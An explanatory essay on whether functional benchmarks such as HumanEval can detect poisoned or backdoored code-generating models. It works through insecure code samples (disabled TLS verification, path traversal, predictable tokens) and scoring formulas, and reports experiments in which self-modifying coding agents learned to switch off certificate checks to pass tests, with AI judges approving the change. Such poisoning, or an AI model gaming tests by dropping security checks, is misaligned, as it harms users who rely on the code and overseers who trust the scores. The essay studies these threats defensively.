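# Whether functional correctness benchmarks reveal poisoned code generators

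## Background: poisoned training data and the tests code models are given

A code generator is a language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. To adapt one to their own work, teams often train an existing model further on programming tasks and solutions downloaded from public sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face. This public data can contain insecure solutions that someone put there on purpose. Suppose a team trains a model this way, and it gets a normal score on HumanEval, a standard test of whether the Python functions a model writes work. The team wants to know whether that score rules out poisoning.

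Functional correctness benchmarks do not reveal poisoned code generators. HumanEval, for example, measures whether programs return the right results on short exercises. A model can still do well on these while writing insecure code for the few kinds of task that the poisoned training examples covered.

The remaining, narrower question is whether the score carries any information about tampering. It might, because bad training examples could damage a model's general ability as a side effect and so lower the score. Answering this question requires defining some terms and being fairly exact about what a benchmark run counts.

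### Fine-tuning and poisoned samples

The extra training is called fine-tuning. The model starts with weights learned from a very large body of text and code. Fine-tuning presents it with task descriptions and their solutions, and adjusts the weights to make each solution a more probable continuation of its description. Even a small set of examples can change how well a model performs. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models of up to 137 billion parameters on just 374 short Python tasks, which raised the share of unseen tasks solved by about 10 percentage points for most model sizes.

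If a few hundred good pairs can do that, a few bad ones might also have an effect. A *poisoned sample* is a training example whose task description is ordinary and whose solution works but is insecure. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, write a clean sample as (x_c, y_c), a description and its code, and a poisoned one as (x_c, y_p). The description is unchanged, but an insecure program that does the same job replaces the secure one.

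Their illustration is a TLS context. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts web connections and lets a program check who is at the other end; its predecessor was SSL, and the old name survives in Python's `ssl` module. A context is the object that holds a connection's settings. For the same description, the two solutions look roughly like this:

```python
# secure solution
context = ssl.create_default_context()
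context.check_hostname = True
context.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_REQUIRED

# insecure solution
context = ssl.create_default_context()
context.check_hostname = False
context.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_NONE
```

Only two values differ. A program using the first context rejects a server whose certificate is invalid or belongs to a different host. A program using the second connects to any server, so an attacker who controls some point on the network path can pose as the intended one. Both programs connect to an honest server, so an ordinary test passes either way. The *targeted pattern* is the kind of task for which the poison teaches an insecure solution, here any request to set up a TLS connection.

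A CWE is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered list of software weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The missing certificate check is CWE-295. The *insecure rate* is the share of generated programs that contain a given weakness, and attack papers often call it the attack success rate.

Cotroneo and colleagues measured how much a small amount of poison changes that rate. They replaced 20 secure solutions in their data, 2.9% of the total, with insecure equivalents. They then fine-tuned two pre-trained models on this data, trained a third from scratch, and reviewed every generated snippet by hand. Without poison, the insecure rate was 0%. With it, CodeT5+, a model of 220 million parameters, reached 36.4% on the group of weaknesses that includes certificate validation (12 of 33 test tasks) and 41.2% on another group, in which unchecked user input reaches a sensitive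 function (14 of 34). The test sets are tiny, as is the model by current standards, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, but a rise from zero to about a third with only 20 poisoned examples is harder to dismiss. The threat is not confined to old architectures. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested a poison detector on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, with between 1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Disabled certificate validation was one of their three target weaknesses.

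### With and without a trigger

In the experiment with 20 samples, an ordinary request was enough to make the model produce insecure code. Some poisoning adds a *trigger*, and the model behaves normally unless the prompt contains it. Yan and colleagues use the word "backdoor" only for this variant. To create a backdoor, the attacker pairs insecure code with prompts that contain the trigger, such as a particular comment. The attacker can also poison a model without a trigger by pairing the insecure code with ordinary prompts.

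In the TLS example, a model poisoned without a trigger is liable to drop the certificate check for anyone who asks for a TLS context. A backdoored model drops it only when the request also contains the trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger may ask for a hundred TLS contexts and get all of them with the check in place. The trigger can look ordinary. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the formatting of the code already in the prompt, so a developer whose editor applies the automatic formatter Yapf supplies the trigger unknowingly.

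Whether poisoning is untargeted or targeted matters even more for benchmark scores. Improta (2024) draws this distinction in *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make a model worse across the board, while targeted poisoning is meant to cause bad behaviour on particular inputs. *Train in Vain* (2026) uses untargeted poisoning to protect code datasets. The owner alters the code so that it still runs, but a model trained on it without permission loses ability. The paper demonstrates the damage with unit-test scores on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. A functional benchmark is the right instrument here because the attack is meant to lower the score.

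Poisoning that teaches insecure code has nearly the opposite aim. Improta counts such an attack as successful only if the poisoned model still writes correct code but writes insecure code on tasks that resemble the poisoned ones. The team would therefore see a normal score from either a clean model or a successfully poisoned one. Whether real attacks meet both conditions is an empirical question.

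### Unit tests, HumanEval and MBPP

A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. One task that Austin and colleagues used is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. In its three tests, the expected results are False for 70, False for 23 and True for 73 (the reverse of 73 is 37, and 2 × 37 − 1 = 73). *Functional correctness* means that a program gives the required results on the tests written for it, regardless of how it computes them.

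The older way to grade generated code was with a *similarity metric*, a score for how closely the code matches a reference solution. Examples include edit distance, BLEU and CodeBLEU (BLEU with syntax and data flow added). Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that matching cannot give credit to the many different programs that do the same thing as the reference. They proposed running the code instead, and published HumanEval for this purpose.

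HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems, each with a function signature, a short description of what the function should do, and unit tests. The average is 7.7 tests per problem. Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to existing problem collections are easy to find. In one problem, the function must return a list with every element increased by one, and in another it must return the sum of the odd elements in even positions.

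MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came out a month later from Austin and colleagues at Google. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks and three tests for each; 500 of the tasks are for testing models. Austin and colleagues labelled a random 100 tasks, allowing more than one label per task, and found that 58% were mathematical, 43% involved lists and 19% involved text strings. A request for a TLS context would be unusual in either collection.

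### From a prompt to a score

In the original HumanEval procedure, each prompt consists of a short header, the function signature and the problem description. The model continues the text until it begins a new function or class. Because the model picks each token partly at random, the same prompt yields different programs, and Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem. They ran each program against the problem's tests inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code from doing damage. The sandbox also blocked all network traffic except what the experiment required, so a program's attempt to open a TLS connection to an outside server would have failed whether or not it checked certificates.

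The results go into *pass@k*, the estimated probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the unit tests of a task. If n is the number of programs generated for a problem and c the number that passed, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is easy to read: among all possible selections of k programs from the n, it is the share that contains no passing program. Subtracting it from one gives the share with at least one. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

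Suppose n = 10 programs are generated and c = 3 pass. For k = 1 the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, which is the pass rate. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, about 0.917. Chen and colleagues warn that calculating 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ from the pass rate instead, which gives 0.832, is biased. That formula allows the same failed program to be drawn more than once, so its estimates are too low on average.

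For a question about poisoning, the thing to notice is what c counts. If the task had been to set up a TLS context and all three passing programs had skipped the certificate check, c would still be 3 and both estimates would stand. (Secure-pass@k repairs this by counting only programs that also pass a security check.)

Many evaluations now skip random sampling and have the model take the most probable token at every step. This yields one fixed program per problem, so pass@1 is the share of problems solved, and each HumanEval problem counts for 0.6 percentage points. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this method with HumanEval+, an extension with roughly 764 further tests per problem. The extra tests catch programs that passed the original ones despite a subtle error in an unusual case. They measure functional correctness more reliably, but they still check only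 whether the code works.

### How much room HumanEval has left

When HumanEval was released, the 12-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. Strong models now get close to the maximum score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) cite HumanEval as an example of a saturated benchmark, one on which the leading systems score nearly the same. They base this on the 2024 AI Index report. Their own analysis of 60 benchmarks finds high or very high saturation in 29.

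It would be easy to blame saturation for HumanEval's silence about poison, but I don't think the blame belongs there.

Saturation makes it hard to rank the best models, but it would not hide a collapse, since a model that starts at 85% can still lose many points. A harder benchmark of the same type would separate strong models again, but it still would not test how their code handles certificates.

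Poisoning research still relies on HumanEval. *Train in Vain* calls pass@k the "de facto standard" for functional correctness. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tran and colleagues use pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP to check that their backdoored models still perform on regular tasks. Before poisoning, their starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, scored 85.4% on HumanEval and 90.5% on MBPP.

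Comparing a poisoned model with its own starting point, as they do, mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of the extra training. Fine-tuning changes scores by itself, as the ten-point gain on MBPP showed. A better reference is a *clean comparison model*, the same base model fine-tuned in the same way on data known to be free of poison. The team in the opening example has only its *suspect model*, the fine-tuned model whose training data may contain poison, and a public leaderboard to compare it with, so a "normal" score means little more than an unsurprising one.

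## Why insecure code passes the same unit tests

A unit test runs a program on selected inputs in the test machine's environment. Security depends on how the program behaves with inputs and in environments that the tests don't cover, because attackers look for those. Two programs can therefore give the same results on every test even though only one of them is secure.

The insecure solution in a poisoned sample behaves like the secure one on the inputs and in the conditions that people ordinarily have in mind, which are also the ones they write tests for. Cotroneo and colleagues call the two solutions "semantically equivalent", but they cannot behave alike in all circumstances, because then they would be equally secure.

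*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes a real bug in the compiler for Vyper, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. To assign one array to another, the compiler produced code that stored the new length and then copied the data. If the array in the assignment referred to itself, a bounds check that should have failed passed, and the program could write outside the array's memory. The fix copies the data before storing the length. According to Haynes, every functional test in the project still passes if the two lines are swapped back.

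### A file reader, a TLS client and a token generator

How hard it is to write a test that catches the insecure version depends on the weakness. Sometimes one odd input is enough.

Suppose a function must return the text of a report, given the report's name. The reports are in the folder `/srv/reports`.

```python
from pathlib import Path
BASE = Path("/srv/reports")

# secure version
def read_report(name):
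    path = (BASE / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(BASE):
        raise ValueError("outside the report folder")
    return path.read_text()

# insecure version
def read_report(name):
    return (BASE / name).read_text()
```

Many programmers would write the insecure version first. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a name that begins with them can lead out of the report folder. This weakness is CWE-22, path traversal, one of the 24 that Cotroneo and colleagues put into their poisoned data.

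| Test | Secure version | Insecure version |
|---|---|---|
| `june.txt` returns its text | pass | pass |
| `2026/june.txt`, in a subfolder, returns its text | pass | pass |
| `missing.txt` raises a file-not-found error | pass | pass |
| `2026/../june.txt` returns the text of `june.txt` | pass | pass |
| `../private.txt` raises a `ValueError` | pass | **fail** |
| `/etc/passwd` raises a `ValueError` | pass | **fail** |

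The first three tests follow naturally from the task description. Someone writing the fourth would already be suspicious of dots in paths, but the test still doesn't distinguish the secure version from the insecure one because its path leaves only the subfolder. The last test does distinguish them because Python discards the base folder when the name is an absolute path.

Even a tester who thinks of `../private.txt` can miss the vulnerability. If no such file exists, the insecure version raises a file-not-found error and passes any test that counts every error as a refusal. The tester has to place a readable file outside the folder and check that the function refuses to read it.

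Unit tests can miss other absent checks in the same way. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) wrote a small set of tasks in which a function returns records from a store, some of them restricted to certain users. Their tests checked that the function returned the requested records but not that it withheld the restricted ones, so code without the access check passed. In another set, a function downloads a page from a host on an approved list and follows redirects. The insecure version checks only the first host, but both versions passed because no test included a redirect to a host off the list.

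For a TLS client, no choice of input is enough to distinguish secure code from insecure code. An example is a function that downloads the page at a given web address, written once with the secure TLS context from the earlier example and once with the insecure one.

| Test | Secure version | Insecure version |
|---|---|---|
| Server with a valid certificate: returns the page | pass | pass |
| Page missing on that server: raises a "404" error | pass | pass |
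| Server switched off: raises a connection error | pass | pass |
| Server with an expired certificate: refuses to connect | pass | **fail** |
| Server with another host's certificate: refuses to connect | pass | **fail** |
| Server with a certificate it signed itself: refuses to connect | pass | **fail** |

The argument is an ordinary web address in all six rows. The rows differ in the server at that address, so the tester has to set up a server with a bad certificate and run the program against it. Few unit tests do this. Many replace the network with a stand-in that returns a fixed page, so no certificate is involved. Roesner and Kohno call this flaw "functionally invisible" on neutral tasks because the connection is less secure, but everything the user expects still happens.

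An insecure token generator can produce outputs that look right. Suppose a website sends password-reset links, each containing a long random token. Anyone who can predict the token can take over the account.

```python
import random, secrets

# secure version
def new_token():
    return secrets.token_hex(16)

# insecure version
def new_token():
    return f"{random.getrandbits(128):032x}"
```

Both functions return 32 hexadecimal digits, which is 128 bits. The `secrets` module gets its bits from the operating system's cryptographic source. The `random` module uses the Mersenne Twister, a generator designed for simulations. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs from it can calculate its internal state and predict every later output. Each token uses four outputs, so 156 consecutive tokens are enough. An attacker could request 156 resets for their own account, then one for the victim's,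 and predict the victim's token, provided nothing else in the program draws random numbers in between. This weakness is CWE-330, insufficiently random values, which is also on Cotroneo and colleagues' list.

| Test | Secure version | Insecure version |
|---|---|---|
| The token has 32 characters | pass | pass |
| It contains only the digits 0–9 and a–f | pass | pass |
| 100,000 tokens contain no repeats | pass | pass |
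| All 16 digits turn up about equally often | pass | pass |
| Two calls, each after `random.seed(1)`, give different tokens | pass | **fail** |

The last test does distinguish the versions, but only somebody who already suspected the `random` module would write it. It would miss a function that builds its token from the current time, which an attacker can guess by trying recent times. A tester could also carry out the full attack and predict token 157, but would again have to guess which generator the code uses. Reading the source is far easier, because the word `random` is enough to identify the weakness. For this kind of weakness, the evaluation needs a person or a program that reads the code.

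### How few benchmark tasks touch security

HumanEval has no task that opens a TLS connection, so better tests for its existing tasks would not reveal poisoned TLS code. Poisoning can only affect a score through tasks that match the targeted pattern, and general benchmarks contain very few tasks that match any pattern an attacker would pick.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the security-relevant tasks in HumanEval or MBPP. The closest evidence comes from Austin and colleagues, who labelled 100 MBPP tasks and found that most involved mathematics, lists or text strings. *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark for the security of generated web servers, criticises current functional correctness benchmarks in general for leaving security out.

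A few HumanEval problems involve security-relevant choices. One supplies a list of arithmetic operators and a list of numbers, and the function must return the value of the expression they form. HumanEval's reference solution joins them into a string and evaluates it with Python's `eval`, which executes whatever code it receives. If the input came from an untrusted user, this would be a serious vulnerability (CWE-95, eval injection). A solution that computes the result without `eval` avoids the vulnerability and passes the same tests. Another problem requires the MD5 hash of a string. MD5 is too weak for passwords or signatures, but a program that used a stronger algorithm would fail the tests.

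For a model poisoned to use `eval`, the targeted pattern would come up in perhaps one of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the model's solution there would look like the official one.

### How far poisoning can move the score

A simple formula combines the two obstacles, tests that both versions pass and the scarcity of relevant tasks. Let f be the share of benchmark tasks that meet the targeted pattern, and s the insecure rate on those tasks. On the same tasks, an insecure program passes the unit tests with probability p_insecure and a secure one with probability p_secure. All other tasks have an average pass rate of p_other. The benchmark score is then

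pass rate = (1 − f) · p_other + f · [s · p_insecure + (1 − s) · p_secure]

Now suppose that poisoning raises the insecure rate from s to s + r and changes nothing else. Subtracting the old score from the new one leaves

**change in pass rate = f · r · (p_insecure − p_secure)**

The change in score is the product of three factors, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Even if poisoning is thorough, with r close to 1, the score will not change if the benchmark has no matching tasks or if the secure and insecure versions pass equally often.

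Suppose f is 0.02, or about three HumanEval problems, r is 0.57, meaning the insecure rate rises by 57 percentage points, and insecure programs pass 5 points less often than secure ones. These values are fairly favorable to detection, but the pass rate changes by only 0.02 × 0.57 × (−0.05) = −0.00057, or about −0.06 percentage points. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so the change is about a tenth of a problem, which an evaluation that generates one program per problem cannot register.

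Even if every insecure program failed (a difference of −1), the score would drop by only 1.1 points, or fewer than two problems. If instead every task in the benchmark met the targeted pattern (f = 1) and the difference stayed at −0.05, the score would drop by about 2.9 points. A team could in principle notice that drop, but it would have to know which pattern to fill the benchmark with, and losing 2.9 points is not alarming for a freshly fine-tuned model.

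The formula assumes that poisoning leaves p_other alone. Only measurements on poisoned models can show whether it does.

In the three examples, the two probabilities differed only when the tests used hostile inputs or servers. Adding a hundred TLS tasks to a benchmark would raise f considerably, but the product would still be zero if every test server had a valid certificate.

### Working but insecure code from unpoisoned models

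Unpoisoned models also write a lot of code that works but is insecure. Researchers have measured this with benchmarks that run both functional and security tests on the same program.

*BaxBench* has 392 tasks, covering 28 scenarios for the server side of a web application in each of 14 frameworks. Functional tests check whether the finished server does its job, and scripts written by security experts then attack it while it runs. Across the models tested, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that had passed the functional tests. These results are from early 2025, so the exact share is out of date for current models.

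In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their benchmark, SusVibes, from human programmers' mistakes. They started with more than 20,000 vulnerability fixes in open-source projects and kept those in Python projects that also changed the tests, since the new tests could detect the flaw. For each fix, they went back to the version just before it, and an AI agent deleted the feature that contained the flaw and wrote a request for it that didn't mention security. The coding agent being tested gets this request and the whole project, which averages 236,000 lines of code, and has to write the feature.

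The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and the tests added with the security fix check whether it is secure. The 186 tasks cover 79 CWE types and have a mean of 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests each.

Zhao and colleagues included a task in SusVibes only if the original human-written code, with its flaw, passed all the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. The 186 tasks are therefore documented cases in which insecure code passed a real project's test suite. They can't be used to estimate how common this is, because cases that didn't meet these criteria were excluded. But the condition is not far-fetched, since the flawed code had existed in these projects alongside those tests.

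The best functional result came from Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks. About four in five working solutions failed the security tests, even though the instructions included a general reminder to consider security.

One of these solutions was for Django, a Python web framework. The function `verify_password` compares a password with the stored one. If an account has no usable password, the secure version still runs a dummy check so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately. Its return value was always correct, so no test that compares return values would catch the flaw, but an attacker who measures response times can work out which usernames exist.

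Models with higher functional scores did not write more secure code either. For the tasks that all four of their models had solved, Zhao and colleagues calculated the share of each model's solutions that was secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest functional scores in each of the three agent programs, had the highest share of secure solutions, at 30.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the highest functional scores, had the lowest share, at 18.3%.

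Newer results come from Endor Labs, a company that sells security software for coding agents and runs an extended version of SusVibes. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 21 combinations of agent program and model from the first half of 2026. In September, Haynes added results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Compagna (2026) added results for OpenAI's flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column of the table shows the share of working solutions that were secure.

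| Agent program and model | Results from | Working | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | Endor Labs | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Compagna | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Compagna | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
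| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Compagna | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | Haynes | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

In the two Cursor rows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 used the same agent program on the same benchmark and both had a functional score of 84.9%, but GPT-5.5 wrote working and secure code more than twice as often. Nobody could have guessed this difference from the functional scores alone.

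The newest models do far better on security than those from early 2026. But only 67 of the 156 Fable 5.1 solutions that passed the functional tests also passed the security tests.

The first row uses the 186 tasks of the published benchmark, while Endor Labs started from an earlier 200-task version, for which it cites 61% and 10.5% for the same pairing of SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. Compagna gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9% and Haynes gives 37.4%, a difference of one task. Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, although its scoring shows some restraint. Compagna explains that the leaderboard leaves out tasks whose security tests depend on details that no independent programmer would be likely to guess, which applies to only a few. The leaderboard also gives no credit for solutions that the model had evidently memorised or looked up.

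The strictness of some tests is a reason for caution about the rest, because a program can fail a security test without being exploitable. Zhao and colleagues had people check every security test for this problem and rewrote those tied too closely to one solution. Every task in SusVibes is also one where a human programmer had already made a mistake, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday programming.

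The share of insecure programs a model writes is hard to interpret as a sign of poisoning because the normal share depends on the tasks. In Cotroneo and colleagues' experiment, models wrote no insecure programs without poisoning, so any insecure program was a warning sign. On tasks like those in SusVibes, even clean models often write insecure code, so a high share points to poisoning only if it is well above that of a clean comparison model.

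### When functional tests do tell the versions apart

Ordinary test data sometimes exposes a weakness by luck. For example, a function might look up a customer by pasting the name into a database query between single quotation marks. This allows SQL injection (CWE-89), in which an attacker enters query code instead of a name. The function also fails on O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the name early and causes a syntax error. The secure version passes the name separately from the query and finds O'Brien. A tester who included such a name only to make the test data realistic would catch the flaw. Here p_insecure is below p_secure, so poisoning would slightly lower the score on a benchmark that included this task.

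An agent that pays more attention to security can also score lower on a purely functional benchmark. Secure code often has to do more, which creates more chances for mistakes. Zhao and colleagues saw a hint of this when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to pick the likely weaknesses from a list before it wrote any code. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked at all fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The researchers suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

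Roesner and Kohno went further and built tests that only insecure code could pass, which they used to attack self-modifying coding agents. Such an agent runs a fixed language model with a set of instructions and tools, tries some benchmark tasks, and then rewrites its own instructions and tools to score higher next time. Because the model's weights never change, the attacker supplies the benchmark instead of poisoned samples.

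In Roesner and Kohno's main experiment, each task was to download something over HTTPS, and every test server used a self-signed certificate. A client that checks certificates refuses to connect and fails the test. Two of the agents, SICA and Hyperagents, soon gave themselves instructions to switch the check off. The researchers then set them ten neutral download tasks, three times each, with servers whose certificates were valid. All 30 programs from each agent skipped the check. Agents that had evolved on a version of the benchmark that differed only in having trusted certificates wrote no programs that skipped it.

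The third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, gave the same result with Qwen3.5-397B, one of the models tested, but only after the researchers changed the agent's internal prompt to encourage reusable code snippets. The original prompt included an instruction to avoid improvements specific to one task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the modified agent still wrote safe code.

A follow-up experiment concerned YAML, a text format for configuration files. In Python's usual YAML library, the function `safe_load` produces only plain data, while `unsafe_load` can create arbitrary Python objects, which lets a malicious file run its own code. After evolving on a poisoned benchmark, the modified Darwin Gödel Machine used `unsafe_load` in all 30 programs for neutral tasks. The other two agents instead moved to an intermediate option called `FullLoader`, SICA in 9 of 30 programs and Hyperagents in 23. `FullLoader`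 is less dangerous because a file can't directly run code through it in current versions of the library, but it still gives the file access to parts of the running program. Before any evolution, none of the three agents used `unsafe_load` or `FullLoader`. Each agent was run only once, so the exact counts are uncertain.

In these experiments p_insecure is higher than p_secure, so by the formula the score rises as the code gets less secure. A team that watched only the benchmark would have seen its agent improve. In SICA's review step, three language-model judges examine each proposed modification. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed switching off the certificate check everywhere as a way to pass more tests.

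Roesner and Kohno also tried to reverse the contamination. They took one contaminated version of each of the three agents and let it evolve further on the clean twin, where every server had a trusted certificate. Every task there was an HTTPS download, so f was 1 and the benchmark was about as relevant as a functional benchmark can be. All three agents reached a perfect score, but on the neutral download tasks they still skipped the certificate check, in 28 of 30 programs for the Darwin Gödel Machine and in all 30 for each of the others.

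## Why similarity scores barely move

Similarity metrics compare a program's text with a reference solution, so they can detect differences that unit tests miss, such as whether `verify_mode` is `CERT_REQUIRED` or `CERT_NONE`. If the reference is secure, an insecure program usually loses points for such a difference, but very few. A secure program that differs from the reference only in its variable names can lose many more.

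### Edit distance and BLEU on a function of 20 tokens

Suppose a company inspects every file before anyone may install it and records the hashes of the files it approves. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents.

```python
def approve(file, approved):
    file = sha256(file)
    approved[file] = True
```

The helper function `sha256` returns a file's hash as text. An insecure version calls `md5` instead and is otherwise identical. Attackers can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so they could get a harmless file approved and then replace it with a malicious one. This weakness is CWE-327, use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. A harmless variant keeps `sha256` and only renames the variable `file` to `data`.

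Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Turning `sha256` into `md5` takes five edits, because the 5 can stay. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. The secure function has 78 characters, including spaces and line breaks, so the insecure version scores 1 − 5/78 = 0.94. Renaming the variable takes four substitutions in each of four places, so the harmless variant scores 1 − 16/78 = 0.79.

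BLEU comes from machine translation and compares tokens instead of characters. In code, a token is a name, a keyword, a number, a bracket or another symbol. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share p_n of the generated program's n-grams that also occur in the reference. If the program repeats an n-gram more often than the reference does, the surplus copies don't count as matches. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty:

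BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty BP is 1 unless the generated program is shorter than the reference. In that case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the generated program.

The function above has 20 tokens, and `sha256` is the 11th. Replacing it changes one token, two pairs, three runs of three and four runs of four. The variable `file` occurs at positions 4, 9, 13 and 17. No run of four contains two of these positions, so renaming the variable changes four times as many n-grams.

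| N-grams that match the reference | `md5` for `sha256` | `data` for `file` |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 19/20 | 16/20 |
| Pairs | 17/19 | 11/19 |
| Runs of three | 15/18 | 6/18 |
| Runs of four | 13/17 | 1/17 |
| **BLEU** | **0.86** | **0.31** |

The insecure version scores nearly three times as high as the harmless one. In the TLS example, where two of 19 tokens differ, the same calculation gives a BLEU of 0.79. A small change affects the score even less in a longer program, and one insecure token in the middle of a 200-token program leaves BLEU at 0.99.

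### The four parts of CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, set out to fix BLEU's indifference to how programs work. Their score is a weighted sum:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted match + γ · tree match + δ · data-flow match

The weighted match is the share of single tokens that match, with each of the language's keywords counting five times as much as any other token. In the example, `def` and `True` are keywords, so the total weight is 18 + 2 × 5 = 28. The insecure version matches 27/28 of that weight, and the renamed version matches 24/28.

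For the tree match, a parser turns each program into a syntax tree, which records how its parts nest. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the generated program. Ren and colleagues drop the tree's leaves, which hold the names, to compare only structure. A call to `md5` with one argument then has the same subtree as a call to `sha256` with one argument.

The data-flow match compares where each variable's value comes from. In `approve`, the second value of `file` comes from the first, and the index in the last line comes from the second. The score is the share of such links in the reference that the generated program also has. CodeBLEU replaces all variable names with numbered placeholders before comparing the links, so renaming `file` doesn't lower the score. Calling `md5` doesn't lower it either, since the links are the same.

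| Part | `md5` for `sha256` | `data` for `file` |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Weighted match | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Tree match | 1 | 1 |
| Data-flow match | 1 | 1 |
| **CodeBLEU, equal weights** | **0.96** | **0.79** |
| CodeBLEU, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

If an implementation also counts longer n-grams in the weighted match, the result for that component is close to plain BLEU. If we treat the two values as the same, weighting the components equally gives scores of 0.93 and 0.65.

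With equal weights, then, half of the score is the same whichever hash function the program calls. The last row uses the weights that Ren and colleagues recommend because the resulting scores agreed best with programmers' ratings of the code. With those weights, four fifths of the score is unaffected. CodeBLEU treats the harmless variant more fairly than BLEU does, which was one of its purposes, but the insecure version's score also rises, from 0.86 to 0.98.

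Some small changes do affect the two structural parts. In an example from the CodeBLEU paper, a function returns `x` where the reference returns `y`. BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the tree match is perfect, but the data flows differ. A poisoned model that confused two variables would lose points in the same way. The tree match also falls when `float` replaces `int`, because the parser treats them as different kinds of node. It also treats Python's `True` and `False` as different kinds, so switching off `check_hostname` may stop a few subtrees from matching, depending on the implementation. Replacing `CERT_REQUIRED` with `CERT_NONE` doesn't affect the tree match, because both are ordinary names.

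Insecure programs that leave out a check lose more points than those that swap a name. The insecure file reader from the previous section has no condition and raises no exception, so several subtrees of the secure reference have no match. It is also shorter, which lowers its BLEU score. Secure snippets in Cotroneo and colleagues' data average about 31 tokens and insecure ones 24, and BLEU multiplies the score of a 24-token program by 0.75 when the reference has 31 tokens. This loss is large enough to notice in a single program, but it isn't evidence of insecurity, because a program that performs the check in a separate helper function would also lose points.

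### Where the claim of intact correctness comes from

The claim that poisoned samples leave a model's correctness intact comes from the experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, who measured correctness by edit distance.

The PoisonPy dataset pairs 823 descriptions with short Python snippets, 568 secure and 255 insecure. It draws on SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, two existing collections for testing the security of generated code, with longer programs split into snippets. A secure equivalent with the same description was written for each insecure snippet, so the amount of poison can be set from zero upwards.

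The held-out test set has 100 descriptions, each of which could lead a poisoned model to write insecure code. Of these, 34 involve unchecked user input, 33 involve insecure configuration (including certificate validation), and 33 involve poor data protection, such as weak encryption. Each poisoned training run targeted only one of these groups, using 5 to 40 poisoned samples, or 0.7% to 5.8% of the training data. With three groups, eight amounts of poison and three models, there were 72 poisoned runs.

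The two pre-trained models were CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and the one trained from scratch was Seq2Seq, an older design. Several of the researchers independently reviewed the snippets by hand and then settled the few disagreements. They could not rely on automatic security checkers, which need complete programs, because many of the snippets were fragments.

| Model | Edit-distance score without poison | Average with poison | p-value | Average insecure rate with poison |
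|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 45.96 | 46.55 | 0.108 | 24.2% |
| CodeT5+ | 48.23 | 47.62 | 0.103 | 37.4% |
| Seq2Seq | 26.83 | 29.70 | below 0.0001 | 9.9% |

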